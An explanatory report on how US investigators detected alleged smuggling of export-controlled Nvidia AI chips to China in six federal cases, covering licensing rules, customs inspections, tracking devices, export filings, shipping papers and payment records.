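# How investigators uncovered AI chip smuggling schemes in prosecuted cases

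## The chips, the agencies and the cases on record

AI chip smuggling is the shipment of advanced computer processors abroad in violation of export controls. The processors are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games and are now used to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the ones smugglers want most. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to send the most powerful GPUs to China, on the ground that they could strengthen China's military. Demand in China continued, and a black market grew to meet it. Between August 2025 and October 2026 federal prosecutors brought charges in six investigations of that market. They have described the alleged schemes at length, but it is harder to learn how investigators first noticed them, and the answer depends largely on which papers the courts have made public.

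### When a sale needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and grants licences. It gives each controlled item a classification number, the ECCN. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on that number, the destination, the buyer and the use. In October 2022 BIS created a number for advanced AI chips. A chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip was controlled if it scored 4,800 or more and had fast enough connections to other chips. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992. Its successor, the H100, scores about three times as much.

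Nvidia responded with versions of both chips for the Chinese market that had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a measure of computing power per unit of chip area, which brought the slower versions under control too. The newer H200 and B200, which appear in several of the prosecutions, far exceed the threshold. The control extends to servers that contain such chips and to baseboards, which hold several GPUs (usually eight) inside a server. Hong Kong counts as China for these purposes.

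The 2023 rule also covered several dozen other countries, and buyers anywhere whose parent company is headquartered in China. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not on the list of countries. A dealer in California could therefore ship H100 servers to a Malaysian company's data centre in Kuala Lumpur without a licence, as long as the servers would stay there. But if the Malaysian buyer sends them on to China, that shipment needs a US licence, and if the dealer knows from the start that China is the real destination, the first shipment already counts as an export to China. Sending goods through a third country like this is called transshipment. Diversion is the broader term for delivering controlled goods to any user or country other than the one declared.

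The offence is hard to detect because a lawful sale to Malaysia and the first leg of an unlawful sale to China can involve the same server, port and form. The two differ in where the goods will end up and what the exporter knows, and prosecutors have to prove both.

Two rule changes came after nearly all of the charged conduct. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200 to vetted customers in China. The Wire China noted that the Justice Department announced a smuggling case the same day, and that many of the chips in it were H200s. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department said advanced chips would need a licence for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The gap that the alleged schemes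 used is therefore narrower now than it was for the defendants.

### Who investigates

BIS enforces export controls as well as licensing exports. Special agents in its Office of Export Enforcement investigate violations and can detain a shipment, which means holding it while they establish whether the export is lawful. Seizure is a further step that takes the goods from their owner. BIS officials also conduct end-use checks, in which they visit foreign buyers to see whether controlled goods are where the exporter declared them to be.

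Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers inspect cargo and travellers entering and leaving the country at ports and airports. They can use export filings (EEI), the electronic declarations that exporters must submit for most sizeable commercial shipments. Each filing lists the goods, their value, their destination and their licence status, and is stored in a government database, the Automated Export System (AES).

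Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) is the investigative branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement and regularly handles smuggling cases. CBP and HSI work together at the border. In February 2026, officers from both agencies stopped Matthew Kelly, one of the later defendants, at Newark airport on his return from Rome and kept his laptop and phone, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case Linked To Supermicro Servers*. The FBI gets involved in these cases mainly through counterintelligence, its work to stop foreign governments from obtaining American secrets and technology.

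None of the four can charge anyone. The US attorney for the district does that, usually with lawyers from the Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section in Washington. Prosecutors have two main statutes to choose from. Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 carries up to 20 years in prison. The other statute covers smuggling goods out of the country, and one of the Houston defendants faces up to ten years for conspiring to do that.

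Most of the cases were joint investigations, and the credits in an announcement don't reliably show who began the work. For the Houston investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* lists the Dallas offices of BIS and HSI and the New York and Washington offices of the FBI, any of which might have had the first lead.

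### What each kind of document reveals

To arrest someone before a grand jury has indicted them, an agent files a criminal complaint supported by a sworn affidavit. A magistrate judge must find probable cause, so the agent has to set out the evidence and usually explains where it came from, such as a tip, a search of export filings or a message on a phone. This makes complaint affidavits the best public source on investigators' methods. In the case against Kelly and two others, for example, the agent recounts that BIS received an anonymous email in early 2024 with screenshots of the suspects' correspondence. That email was a first signal, meaning the information that led investigators to open a case. But the agent only has to show probable cause, and can leave out informants, intelligence leads and anything that might harm a continuing investigation.

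An indictment is a formal charge by a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears the prosecution's evidence in secret. It must state the alleged crime, but prosecutors don't have to explain how they discovered it. Even detailed indictments can leave this out. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Super Micro indictment includes encrypted messages and surveillance footage of two men preparing dummy servers for a government inspection. Readers can't tell from this description when the FBI obtained the footage or whether agents had already opened the case by then.

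Plea agreements are stronger evidence of what happened, since the defendant admits the facts in them, but they contain little about how the scheme was detected, which a guilty plea makes largely irrelevant. Much of the text deals with the plea bargain itself. For example, CyberScoop found that the agreement of Alan Hao Hsu, the main Houston defendant, included a warning that he could lose his citizenship. An agreement can also show that a defendant has become a possible witness. EconoTimes reported that Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, in the Super Micro case, must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask for them.

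Press releases are not sworn statements. Prosecutors write them to announce a result and choose what to include, which sometimes means describing how investigators worked. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint Alleging They Illegally Shipped to China Sensitive Microchips* mentions a review of export records, business records and company websites, and a search of the suspects' phones. Officials' quotations call for more caution. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers* (2026), an FBI official asserts that the defendant sold the technology to the Chinese government. Prosecutors do not need to prove that a buyer was a government to convict someone of exporting without a licence, so a court may never test the assertion.

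Sources disagree about whether the charging document in the case of Kelly and his co-defendants, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English, is an indictment or a complaint. CRN called it an indictment, but Nvidia's spokesperson, in a comment to CRN, called it a complaint. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the government had until June to decide on formal charges, which makes sense only if no grand jury had yet acted. The document also reads like an agent's affidavit, with the tip and the airport stop told in order, and the table below treats it as one.

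On that reading, complaints are public in three of the six investigations, while the other three rest on indictments. This difference limits every comparison between methods. If anonymous tips or cargo inspections seem to matter more in the first three, one reason may be that an agent had to explain his grounds in the complaint. There may have been a tip even if an indictment doesn't mention one. Sealed records limit the comparison further. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, found in December 2025 that many records in Hsu's case were still unavailable on the federal courts' database, two months after his guilty plea.

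### The six investigations

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, near Los Angeles. According to the complaint, it was founded shortly after BIS began to require licences for the chips it later exported. It shipped to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia but received payments from companies in Hong Kong and China.

In Florida, prosecutors charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology to China*. The alleged front was a Tampa company called Janford Realtor. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), a secondary account of four of the cases, reports that 400 A100s were exported through Malaysia and Thailand and that agents stopped the export of 50 H200s. The Tampa Free Press'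 *Fake Florida Realty Firm At Center Of $4 Million AI Chip Smuggling Ring* dates the scheme from September 2023 to November 2025.

Operation Gatekeeper has two branches. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted to a scheme to export H100s and H200s with false shipping papers. Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who heads the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics firm and a Chinese AI company. Their alleged conduct began a year before Hsu's, on 1 November 2023 according to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* against Gong.

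The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a California manufacturer. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use and then send them on to China. Super Micro is not a defendant.

Zheng, Kelly and English allegedly tried to buy servers for China through a company in Thailand. The manufacturer, probably Super Micro again, put the order on hold and refunded the deposit after staff at the chip supplier said they were suspicious. Nvidia says the three never received GPUs from it. Greg Lui, the most recent defendant, owned Earthmade Computer in the San Gabriel Valley, east of Los Angeles. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer servers* (2026)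 dates his alleged exports to 2023 and 2024.

| Case and court | Defendants | Dates of conduct | Value in the charges | Public document | Latest confirmed status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Central District of California | Chuan Geng, Shiwei Yang | October 2022 to July 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars in chips | Complaint with affidavit | Arrests August 2025; arraignment date 11 September 2025; no plea or verdict confirmed |
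| Janford Realtor, Middle District of Florida | Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li, Jing Chen | September 2023 to November 2025 | $3.89 million in payments from China | Indictment | Arrests November 2025; no plea or verdict confirmed |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Southern District of Texas | Alan Hao Hsu, Hao Global LLC, Fanyue Gong, Benlin Yuan | Hsu and Hao Global: October 2024 to May 2025. Gong and Yuan: from November 2023 | At least $160 million in exports and attempted exports | Complaints against Gong and Yuan; plea papers for Hsu, partly under seal in December 2025 | Hsu and Hao Global: guilty pleas, 10 October 2025; sentence unconfirmed. Gong and Yuan: not guilty pleas; trial postponed June 2026 |
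| Super Micro, Southern District of New York | Wally Liaw, Steven Chang, Willy Sun | From about October 2023 through 2025 | $2.5 billion in purchases; at least $510 million in diverted servers | Indictment; Sun's plea agreement | Sun: guilty plea, October 2026. Liaw: not guilty plea. Chang: fugitive |
| Zheng, Kelly and English (CRN names no court) | Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly, Tommy Shad English | From mid-2023 | $61.8 million order for 232 servers, never filled | Complaint (an indictment, according to CRN) | Arrests March 2026; decision on formal charges due by June 2026, outcome unconfirmed |
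| Earthmade Computer, Central District of California | Greg Lui | 2023 to 2024 | More than $300 million in servers | Indictment | Arrest 1 October 2026; plea and trial date unconfirmed |

The values in these cases can't be meaningfully added together because they measure different things. The Florida figure is money received, the Houston figure includes shipments that failed, and the order from Zheng's group was never completed. Dennis nevertheless totals four of the cases at about $974 million, adding the Florida payments to the value of servers in other cases. That total also counts the Super Micro diversion as $510 million, which prosecutors gave as a minimum for late April to mid-May 2025 alone, so the full amount alleged could be much higher.

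The list of defendants is more certain. On 16 November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) announced, without giving names, that seventeen defendants across six investigations had faced charges under the Trump administration. The table has the same totals if the company Hao Global is counted along with the sixteen people. Press counts also fit. Dennis counts eleven people in the Florida, Houston, Super Micro and Lui cases. Adding Geng, Yang and Hao Global gives fourteen, EconoTimes' figure for five cases, and adding Zheng, Kelly and English gives seventeen. The totals could match by coincidence, but that is unlikely. The official figure leaves out Megaspeed, a Singaporean company still under investigation, and a Taiwanese case against nine people.

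Of the seventeen defendants, only Hsu, Hao Global and Sun have confirmed guilty pleas. The US attorney in Houston called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case. His sentencing was scheduled for 18 February 2026, but the outcome is unconfirmed. Three more defendants have pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not come to the United States. For the other ten, the last confirmed step is an arrest or a scheduled hearing. Some of their cases may have advanced since, because EconoTimes mentions "judgments" and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but it doesn't say which defendants were involved. The charges against those ten are best read as allegations until the judgments and the ruling can be tied to specific cases.

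News reports give two dates for Sun's plea. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, states that he pleaded guilty to four counts in Manhattan on Thursday 8 October. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement 12 November. The first article appeared a month before that, so the October date for the plea itself must be right. The March indictment had three counts against him, and the fourth concerns obstruction of justice. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

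Liaw's trial date is less certain. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reported in October that the court had moved the trial from November 2026 to March 2027. EconoTimes reported on 1 December that Liaw was due in court on 3 May 2027. The trial may have been postponed again, or the May date may be for another proceeding. Both reports are secondary accounts, and the court's calendar would settle the question.

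The delay in Houston concerns the licensing policy itself. Judge Kenneth Hoyt had ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House material on the president's dealings with China over Nvidia chips. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*, Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors might have to call a Commerce Department licensing officer, who could tell the jury that the president's comments had not changed the policy at the time. That seems legally right, since a licence granted to somebody else in 2026 does not cover a shipment in 2024, though a jury may still wonder how dangerous the chips are. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that Hoyt dropped the demand on 15 June 2026, in the last paragraph of an order that postponed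 the trial.

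## Inspected, tracked and detained shipments

The most direct way to catch smuggled GPUs is to open the boxes before they leave the country. Customs officers or BIS agents did so in at least two of the six investigations. In a third, prosecutors say only that law enforcement "disrupted" two shipments. An inspection can start a case or come late in one, when agents already know what they will find.

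### How officers choose, hold and seize a shipment

Exporters must file export information before the goods leave, which gives CBP some time to decide what to inspect. For air cargo, the deadline is at least two hours before scheduled departure. CBP's Automated Targeting System compares the filings with lists of suspect companies and patterns from earlier violations, and flags shipments for officers to examine. BIS agents can also ask port officers to watch for shipments from an exporter under suspicion. Sometimes a freight company or an insider reports a particular pallet.

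Computerised targeting relies heavily on exporters' own descriptions of their goods. In the Department of Justice complaint against Benlin Yuan, the BIS agent Tyler Fox swore that false descriptions are a common way to avoid inspection. But a false description becomes evidence once an officer compares it with the contents of the box.

The export regulations let customs officers and BIS agents open a departing shipment, demand its papers, question the people handling it and forbid a carrier to load it. They don't ordinarily need a warrant at the border, since federal appeals courts have applied the customs exception to outgoing as well as incoming goods. Once a box is open, someone has to work out what the item is, which classification number it falls under and whether its real destination required a licence. This can be difficult even with the goods in hand. When BIS detained roughly $30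 million of equipment in New Jersey in May 2025, agents couldn't identify the model of 23 Nvidia baseboards because someone had altered the labels.

During a detention, BIS asks the owner or the freight forwarder (the company that arranges the transport) for documents showing that the export is lawful. In the New Jersey case, BIS sent a detention notice on 3 June 2025 to a lawyer who had said he represented the owner. Four days later, Yuan recorded a voice message for a colleague about the documents BIS wanted, which included the invoice and proof of payment. An honest exporter should have both on file, but proof of payment is a problem for a front company because payment records tend to lead back to the real buyer. The notice is therefore useful to investigators even if no one answers it truthfully.

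Seizure requires probable cause to believe that somebody is exporting the goods illegally or intends to. The government can then begin forfeiture proceedings to take ownership, and the owner can fight them in court. The public record does not always make clear when a detention has become a seizure. In his affidavit of 28 November 2025, Fox still used the word "detained" for goods that BIS had held since May and June.

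### The ALX shipment of December 2024

In December 2024 ALX Solutions, the company run by Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, shipped H100s and GeForce RTX 4090s. The RTX 4090 is a gaming graphics card, but it is fast enough that exporting it to China requires a licence. US customs checked the shipment, according to the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*, which cites court documents.

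In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, prosecutors add that the label was false. Their sentence about it is unclear and doesn't give the description ALX used. It most likely means that ALX presented the goods as GPUs that could be exported without a licence, when the boxes held GPUs that needed one for China.

The government probably discovered the mismatch through the customs check. Export filings alone could not have revealed it, because they would have carried ALX's own description. A supplier's invoices might have revealed it, but the recorded customs check is a simpler explanation.

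The check may also have begun the case, but this is harder to establish. Prosecutors refer to the December shipment "and at least 20 previous shipments", which is how an investigator might well count them after starting from December and working backwards through the export records. However, a US export control officer in Singapore could not confirm that the goods from a 2023 order had arrived there, and the customer that ALX had named was not at its listed address. If the officer made those enquiries before December 2024, BIS may have asked customs to look at the shipment because it already suspected ALX. Neither the BBC nor the Justice Department dates the enquiries, so either the check or the enquiries could have been the first signal.

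Opening the boxes showed that the shipment contained controlled GPUs and that its description was wrong. Neither fact is enough to prove an unlicensed export to China. The false label is a reason to suspect the declared destination, but it doesn't identify another one, or show who chose the wording or what Geng and Yang knew about it. Officers also couldn't check the contents of the 20 earlier shipments, which had already left. For evidence of the buyers, the defendants' knowledge and the earlier exports, prosecutors turned to payments from Hong Kong and China and to messages on phones that agents seized shortly before the charges were announced.

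The alleged exports continued until July 2025, seven months after the December shipment. Agents may have let ALX keep trading while they gathered evidence, or they may have needed that time to connect one mislabelled shipment with the others. The BBC and the Justice Department also don't say what happened to the December goods after the check.

### The 85 GPUs from Sterling, Virginia

Fox's affidavit against Yuan gives a much fuller account of a detention involving 85 A100s that agents followed in May and June 2025 as part of Operation Gatekeeper. Yuan has pleaded not guilty.

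On 17 May, four days after BIS agents removed the $30 million of equipment from a New Jersey warehouse, a senior employee of Yuan's parent company in Beijing asked him for storage space at short notice. Yuan sent the address of his own company's offices in Sterling, Virginia. The next day, another colleague asked how much room the office had, and Yuan asked in reply whether the goods were GPU servers and how long they would stay.

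Investigators had approached one of Yuan's employees, who was cooperating with them. On 28 May he told them that a shipment of Nvidia GPUs was in the Sterling office and sent photographs of the boxes. A contact in China asked him to remove the Nvidia labels, which he did, and he gave the labels to the agents. On 2 June a carrier collected the GPUs, and the employee sent the agents a photograph of the bill of lading (the transport document for the load), which listed Yuan's company as the shipper.

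Fox writes that agents then "tracked" the GPUs to a logistics warehouse in New Jersey. He doesn't mention a tracking device, and the agents may not have needed one because they had the bill of lading.

BIS agents visited this warehouse on 3 June, on what Fox calls an industry outreach. The staff said they handled only imports, but the agents found the pallet there, waiting for export. Its new labels identified the GPUs as "contactor controllers", which are parts for electrical switches, and the packing slip named a company in Germany. The packing list had a Colorado address that the agents had already seen in the papers for exports to Hong Kong through Canada. An employee of a Shenzhen technology company had registered the German company at the German consulate in China, and he was also the contact for the exports through Canada.

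The agents did not detain the GPUs that day. Soon after the visit, the shipment's freight forwarder and commercial papers changed. Fox gives only the sequence of events, but the visit may well have alarmed somebody. By 6 June the agents knew of a new booking to fly the shipment from Newark to San Francisco and then to a company in Taipei, departing on 8 June. The papers no longer named the German company. They now listed 85 "PCIE modules", a broad term for components that plug into a computer's high-speed internal connection, and named a Massachusetts retailer of Nvidia GPUs as the shipper. The same day, BIS told the forwarder that it was detaining the shipment.

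On 10 June agents opened all 26 boxes on the pallet and counted 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, or $7,800 each. Fox later also dates the detention to 10 June, but he probably means the inspection, since the forwarder had known of the hold for four days. BIS asked for documents about the shipment, which the forwarder could not provide. On 14 June the man who had registered the German company told a group chat that he had given the forwarder two documents. He also posted a catalogue of PCIe modules and a screenshot of the flight details.

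By then the agents had known roughly what was in the boxes for almost two weeks. The inspection gave them the exact model and number of GPUs, and first-hand evidence that the air freight papers were false. It could not prove that the GPUs were going to China. Fox notes that exports to customers in Taiwan would not have required a licence, so if the buyer in Taipei had been genuine, prosecutors would have had false papers but no unlicensed export. The argument for a Chinese destination depends on the Colorado address, the history of the German company and the messages between the alleged conspirators, which are also the main evidence of what Yuan knew.

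The employee's report on 28 May was the first signal about these 85 GPUs, and it led to everything the agents did afterwards. But BIS had already been investigating the people behind the shipment for some time.

### Detentions in Atlanta and the Florida case

BIS had stopped a shipment from the same network three months before the Sterling GPUs moved. The Wire China reconstructed the events from court documents in Alan Hao Hsu's case. Hsu's first order, 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million, left the computer maker Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina in November 2024 and reached Hong Kong through New York and Singapore without trouble. His second order, in three parts, was 300 baseboards for $55.6 million. He falsely told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand. In February 2025 he tried to export the first 32 baseboards through Atlanta, and BIS agents detained them.

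The Wire China doesn't explain why BIS chose that shipment. The reason may have been a targeting match, a tip or an existing inquiry. The date still matters because accounts of Gatekeeper often begin with a tip about a New Jersey warehouse that agents received around 10 May 2025. Fox writes that those agents were already "investigating this scheme". The Atlanta detention, or whatever prompted it, is therefore more likely than the warehouse tip to have been the first signal.

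Hsu learned that BIS had his goods, gave up the Atlanta route and moved his business to a group of warehouses around New York. Detaining a shipment keeps its GPUs out of China, but it warns the owner, and agents then have to find the new route.

In the Florida case, the 400 GPUs that the defendants allegedly exported were shipped from Alabama, where Brian Raymond had his electronics company, according to Fortune (2025). Prosecutors wrote that two more shipments were "disrupted by law enforcement and therefore not completed", according to Courthouse News' *Four arrested in scheme to smuggle AI chips to China* (2025).

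"Disrupted" could mean, for example, that officers detained the boxes at an airport, or that agents spoke to a supplier or forwarder who then cancelled the delivery. Since the wording doesn't establish that anybody opened a box, the Florida case is weak evidence for the value of inspections. It is also unclear whether agents were already watching the group and stepped in when the next shipments were ready, or came across one of those shipments first and discovered the earlier exports from its paperwork.

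The last two shipments failed, but the Export Control Reform Act covers attempts and conspiracies as well as completed exports, so agents can stop the goods and prosecutors can still bring charges. If agents have detained the goods, they can also keep them as evidence. For the 400 GPUs that did leave, prosecutors have to reconstruct the contents and the route from records.

### Tracking devices

Agents can learn where a shipment is going by hiding a tracker in it and letting it travel, but they lose that chance if they detain it. Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) carried an August 2025 Reuters report that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they considered likely to end up in China.

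Reuters relied on anonymous sources in different positions. Two had direct knowledge of the tactic, and five others worked in the AI server supply chain and knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro machines. Two of the five described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with trackers on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the servers. Another had seen images and videos of resellers removing the devices. These people are unlikely to all be wrong that the practice exists, although no agency has confirmed it. HSI and the FBI declined to comment, the Commerce Department didn't respond, and Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up* (2025) repeated the Reuters findings, so it is not a second confirmation.

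Reuters could not determine how often agents had used trackers in chip cases or when they began. The supply-chain sources didn't know who installed the devices or at what point on the route. BIS is typically involved, sometimes with HSI or the FBI, according to the sources. The method dates back to at least 1985, when customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate of controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracking device in it.

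One source told Reuters that agents sometimes install a tracker with only administrative approval, but that a warrant makes it easier to use the results as evidence in a criminal case. This is partly because packages leave public roads. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Supreme Court held that agents needed a warrant to monitor a hidden beeper inside a private house. A manufacturer or seller that is not a suspect may know about the tracker and agree to it, but agents can also install one without telling the company.

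Agents can use a tracker to check a shipment's declared destination, which an inspection can't confirm. If servers declared for Malaysia turn up in Shenzhen, the declaration was false or somebody diverted the goods later. The tracker can't show which, identify the buyer, or prove that the American exporter knew where they would end up. Trackers are also unlikely to start many investigations because, according to Reuters' sources, agents use them only on selected shipments already under investigation. But a tracker on a known exporter's shipment could lead agents to a recipient they didn't know about.

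The ALX case contains the best evidence that people in the trade took trackers seriously. According to Reuters, the affidavit quotes a text message to Yang about H200 servers made by the Taiwanese company Quanta. The sender, whose name is redacted, told her to look carefully for a tracker and added an obscenity about the Trump administration. Because of that remark, the message was probably sent after January 2025, and so after customs had checked the December shipment. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they also routinely inspected diverted servers for trackers.

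The message is more useful to prosecutors as evidence of knowledge than as evidence of tracking, since a person who believes a sale is lawful has little reason to worry that the US government is following the goods. But the sender expressed that worry, so to show what Yang believed, prosecutors would need her reply or evidence that she checked for a tracker. The message doesn't prove that the Quanta servers contained one, and Reuters did not report that agents had used one to find ALX's customers.

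## Export filings, shipping papers and bank records

Inspections and trackers work only on goods that agents can still reach. Once goods are out of reach, agents compare three sets of records. The export filing lists the goods and destination the exporter declared, the carrier's and forwarder's papers show the route and recipient, and bank records identify the payer. In a straightforward sale, the declared buyer receives the goods and pays for them, so the same name should appear in all three. A different name is a reason to ask questions, though honest businesses can also have inconsistent records.

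Agents can search export filings in the Automated Export System by company without alerting anyone. Exporters and freight forwarders have to keep their shipping papers for five years and produce them when the Bureau of Industry and Security asks. Investigators normally need a subpoena to get bank records, unless the bank has already reported its customer.

### The "adapter" filings

The most detailed public account of an AES search comes from Operation Gatekeeper. On 12 May 2025 agents visited the New Jersey warehouse, where two men were covering the labels on Nvidia baseboards with labels for "Sandkyan", a brand that seems not to exist. By the next day, new labels on the outer boxes described the contents as an "adapter group". The warehouse company's representative had already told agents that the pallets were due to go to a shipping company in New York.

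Agents searched AES for that shipping company's filings. The Department of Justice complaint against Benlin Yuan dates the search only to May 2025, but the results included filings up to at least 13 May, so the agents must have run it after they reached the warehouse. They found that on 12 March the company had begun to file exports described as "adapter group", "adapter module" and "adapter board". It left the ECCN field blank in every filing. It also declared that no licence was required and gave the final destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's international airport.

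The description is the most damaging of these entries because it matched the false labels in the warehouse, as BIS agent Christopher O'Neill pointed out in the Department of Justice complaint against Fanyue Gong. The destination is also odd, since an air freight facility handles other people's cargo and has little use for two months' supply of adapters. Even H200s would not have needed a license if they were staying in Canada, so the "No license required" entry was false only if the goods were going on to China or Hong Kong.

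Tyler Fox, the agent in Yuan's case, swore that leaving the ECCN blank is a tactic for hiding what the goods are. That may be right here, but many ordinary electrical parts have no ECCN, so one would expect the field to be blank for a real adapter. The blank field became suspicious once agents had seen that the "adapters" were GPUs.

Neither agent mentions anyone noticing the filings before May, so there is no sign that AES data started the case. Agents had seen one warehouse on two days. The search extended the case further back, to two months of probable exports, and gave them the name of another company to look into.

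The November 2026 controls could make filings more useful as a first sign of smuggling. Gonzalez (2026), in *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries*, writes that the controls target the diversion of advanced chips. A filing that declares such chips for Malaysia without a licence is now suspect in itself, provided the exporter describes the chips accurately.

### Two companies in Colorado

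The Toronto filings listed a company with a Colorado address as the "US principal party in interest", meaning the American party that benefits most from the sale, usually the seller. They also listed an individual as the company's agent, but the contact on the shipping documents was the Shenzhen employee who had registered the German company in the Sterling case. On 16 May, employees of the New York shipping company told investigators that somebody in Hong Kong had directed the exports.

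Agents went to the Colorado address and found a co-working space, which a small firm may well use, but nobody there knew of the company. They also found no valid bank account and no business activity. If their search was thorough, someone else probably paid for the baseboards, which cost about $180,000 each in Alan Hao Hsu's first order.

Investigators have to identify the owner of such a company from state registration papers, visits, bank records and the names on shipping documents, because they can't look the owner up in a federal register. In August 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) announced a final rule ending the requirement for US companies to report their owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

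The shipping documents were the most useful in this case. Agents reviewed the bills of lading for exports that the New York company had handled between 11 and 16 March. One covered three pallets of "adapter groups" and listed a Hong Kong logistics company as both the intermediate and the final recipient. The invoices and the shipper's letter of instruction to the freight forwarder described 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" that the Colorado company had sold to the Hong Kong company.

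Fox does not match this bill of lading to a particular AES filing, but he later writes that the Canadian exports went on to Hong Kong. If the bill covers one of those exports, the government and the carrier were given different destinations. That would make sense, because a carrier needs the real recipient's name to deliver the goods.

Nobody opened those three pallets, which had left two months earlier, in March. Agents believe they held GPUs because the description was false in the same way as in Hsu's exports. The inference is reasonable, since every "Sandkyan" product agents had seen was an Nvidia product. It is strengthened by the packing list for the 85 A100s, which had the same Colorado address, because agents had opened those boxes. A defence lawyer could still fairly point out that the contents of the March pallets are inferred.

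A second Colorado company links the Sterling GPUs to the New Jersey warehouse. After BIS removed the New Jersey goods, this company sent the warehouse's owner a legal demand letter claiming to own the goods. Agents later obtained records showing that a Singapore company had bought the 85 A100s from a Massachusetts retailer and shipped them under the second Colorado company's name and the address of Yuan's Virginia office. Two bills of lading that agents had recovered from discarded packaging in New Jersey listed the same retailer as the seller.

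Links like these show that companies dealt with each other, but not that each company knew what the others were doing. The Massachusetts retailer could lawfully have sold A100s to a real customer in Singapore, and prosecutors have not charged it. On one New Jersey pallet, the agents also found an invoice for 100 H200s that listed an Australian company as the buyer and Australia as the destination. Goods for Australia might pass through New Jersey for ordinary reasons, but it would be unusual for them to stop at a warehouse where men were covering up Nvidia's name.

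O'Neill made a similar comparison to connect Gong with the warehouse. The warehouse's delivery orders had shipping numbers that began with "SD". A photograph in the chat group through which Gong allegedly organised the relabelling showed a list of shipments with numbers in the same format. O'Neill claims only that the formats match, which suggests that the group's members and the warehouse were using the same client's system but does not tie the group to particular pallets.

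The alleged conspirators expected BIS to make such comparisons. On 6 June 2025 a senior employee of Yuan's parent company shared with a group chat a document on how to answer questions about the detained goods. It described the second Colorado company as a shell that could not survive close scrutiny. It also warned that naming the Singapore company might lead BIS to that company's records in SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Yuan replied the next day that if his own company now became the customer, the timing on some of the documents would be wrong and BIS would have doubts. Prosecutors treat the exchange as evidence of a cover-up, and it is far better evidence of intent than a blank field in a database. Yuan's lawyers could answer that he was objecting to the plan.

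### Who paid ALX

In the ALX case, the company supposedly exported the goods to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia but received no payments from them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. It instead received payments from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a company in China in January 2024.

The missing payments are weaker evidence than they seem, because a freight forwarder moves goods for a fee and nobody would expect it to pay for the GPUs. But the forwarder should have been acting for a buyer, and that buyer should have paid. The payments from Hong Kong and China are therefore more important evidence, because they suggest where the buyers were.

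A Hong Kong company could have an innocent reason to pay for servers in Malaysia, for example if its subsidiary runs them there. That explanation would not have helped ALX much once the October 2023 rule covered such subsidiaries, because neither ALX nor its owners ever applied for a licence.

Prosecutors have not publicly linked the $1 million to a particular shipment. It arrived eleven months before the shipment that customs checked, so it more likely paid for some of the earlier ones. A bank transfer record shows the payer, recipient, amount and date, but not what was shipped or where the sellers believed it was going.

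### Money from China and money from Malaysia

The payments to Hsu's company, Hao Global, raise the same suspicion on a larger scale. Prosecutors say it received more than $50 million from China. According to Fox's affidavit, which calls Hao Global only "Houston Company-1", at least $1.5 million came directly from the Hong Kong logistics company that was the recipient on the March bill of lading. The logistics company therefore appears as a payer in Texas and a customer in New York, which is good evidence that the two branches of Gatekeeper served the same network.

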